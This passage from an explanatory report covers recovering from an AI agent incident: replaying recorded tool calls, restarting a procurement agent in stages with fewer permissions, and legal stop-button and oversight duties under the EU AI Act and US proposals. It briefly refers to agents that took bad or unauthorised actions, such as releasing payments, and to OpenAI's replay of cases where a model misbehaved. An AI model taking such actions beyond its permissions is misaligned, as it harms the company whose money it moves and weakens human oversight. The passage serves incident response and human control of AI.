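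An incident is harder to reproduce with a language model than with ordinary software, because the model may respond differently the second time. The engineer should therefore replay the recorded tool calls directly against the gateway to see whether the new rules block them. Running the agent again in the same situation is a useful second test, but one good run doesn't prove that the fault is gone. After an earlier incident, OpenAI similarly replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. These results come from OpenAI's evaluation of its own product.

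If investigators never find the cause, the manager can keep the agent off or restart it with fewer permissions, but shouldn't restore the old configuration in the hope that the fault was a one-off. The procurement agent, for example, could continue automatic matching without the payment tool, while clerks release the money.

The restart should happen in stages even when the cause is known. The agent could spend the first day only reading and matching invoices. On the second day, it could propose payments for the accounts payable manager to approve one by one, and after a week without problems it could return to normal. The manager shouldn't decide on the restart alone, for the same reason that the manager can't overrule a stop.

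### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the clearest legal requirement for a stop. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that human overseers can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. An agent that releases payments would not be in a safe state if its process were frozen but another program could still send a batch of payments.

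Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These include AI for recruiting or evaluating workers, scoring individuals' credit, grading students and running critical infrastructure, as well as AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. Paying a company's invoices isn't on the list, so the Act doesn't require a stop button for the procurement agent, though it would for an agent that ranks job applicants.

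The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses, but EU legislators postponed it to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, it takes effect on August 2, 2028.

From the same dates, Article 26 places duties on deployers, the Act's term for companies that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to believe the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A company would struggle to show that it had met the oversight duty if its clerks had no power to stop a high-risk agent and nobody else on duty could stop it.

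The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that has not become law, addresses developers of the most powerful AI systems, not companies that connect an agent to their finance software. According to The Vanguard USA, Congress is also considering a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

The ten federal practices aren't law either, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. They also expect the definitions of a control incident and a near-miss to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and demands for documents in lawsuits. An operator that records its drills and restart decisions would have those records to produce. The practices don't address legal privilege, which can keep incident reports out of court, so the lawyers advise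 deciding in advance which reports to prepare under a lawyer's direction.
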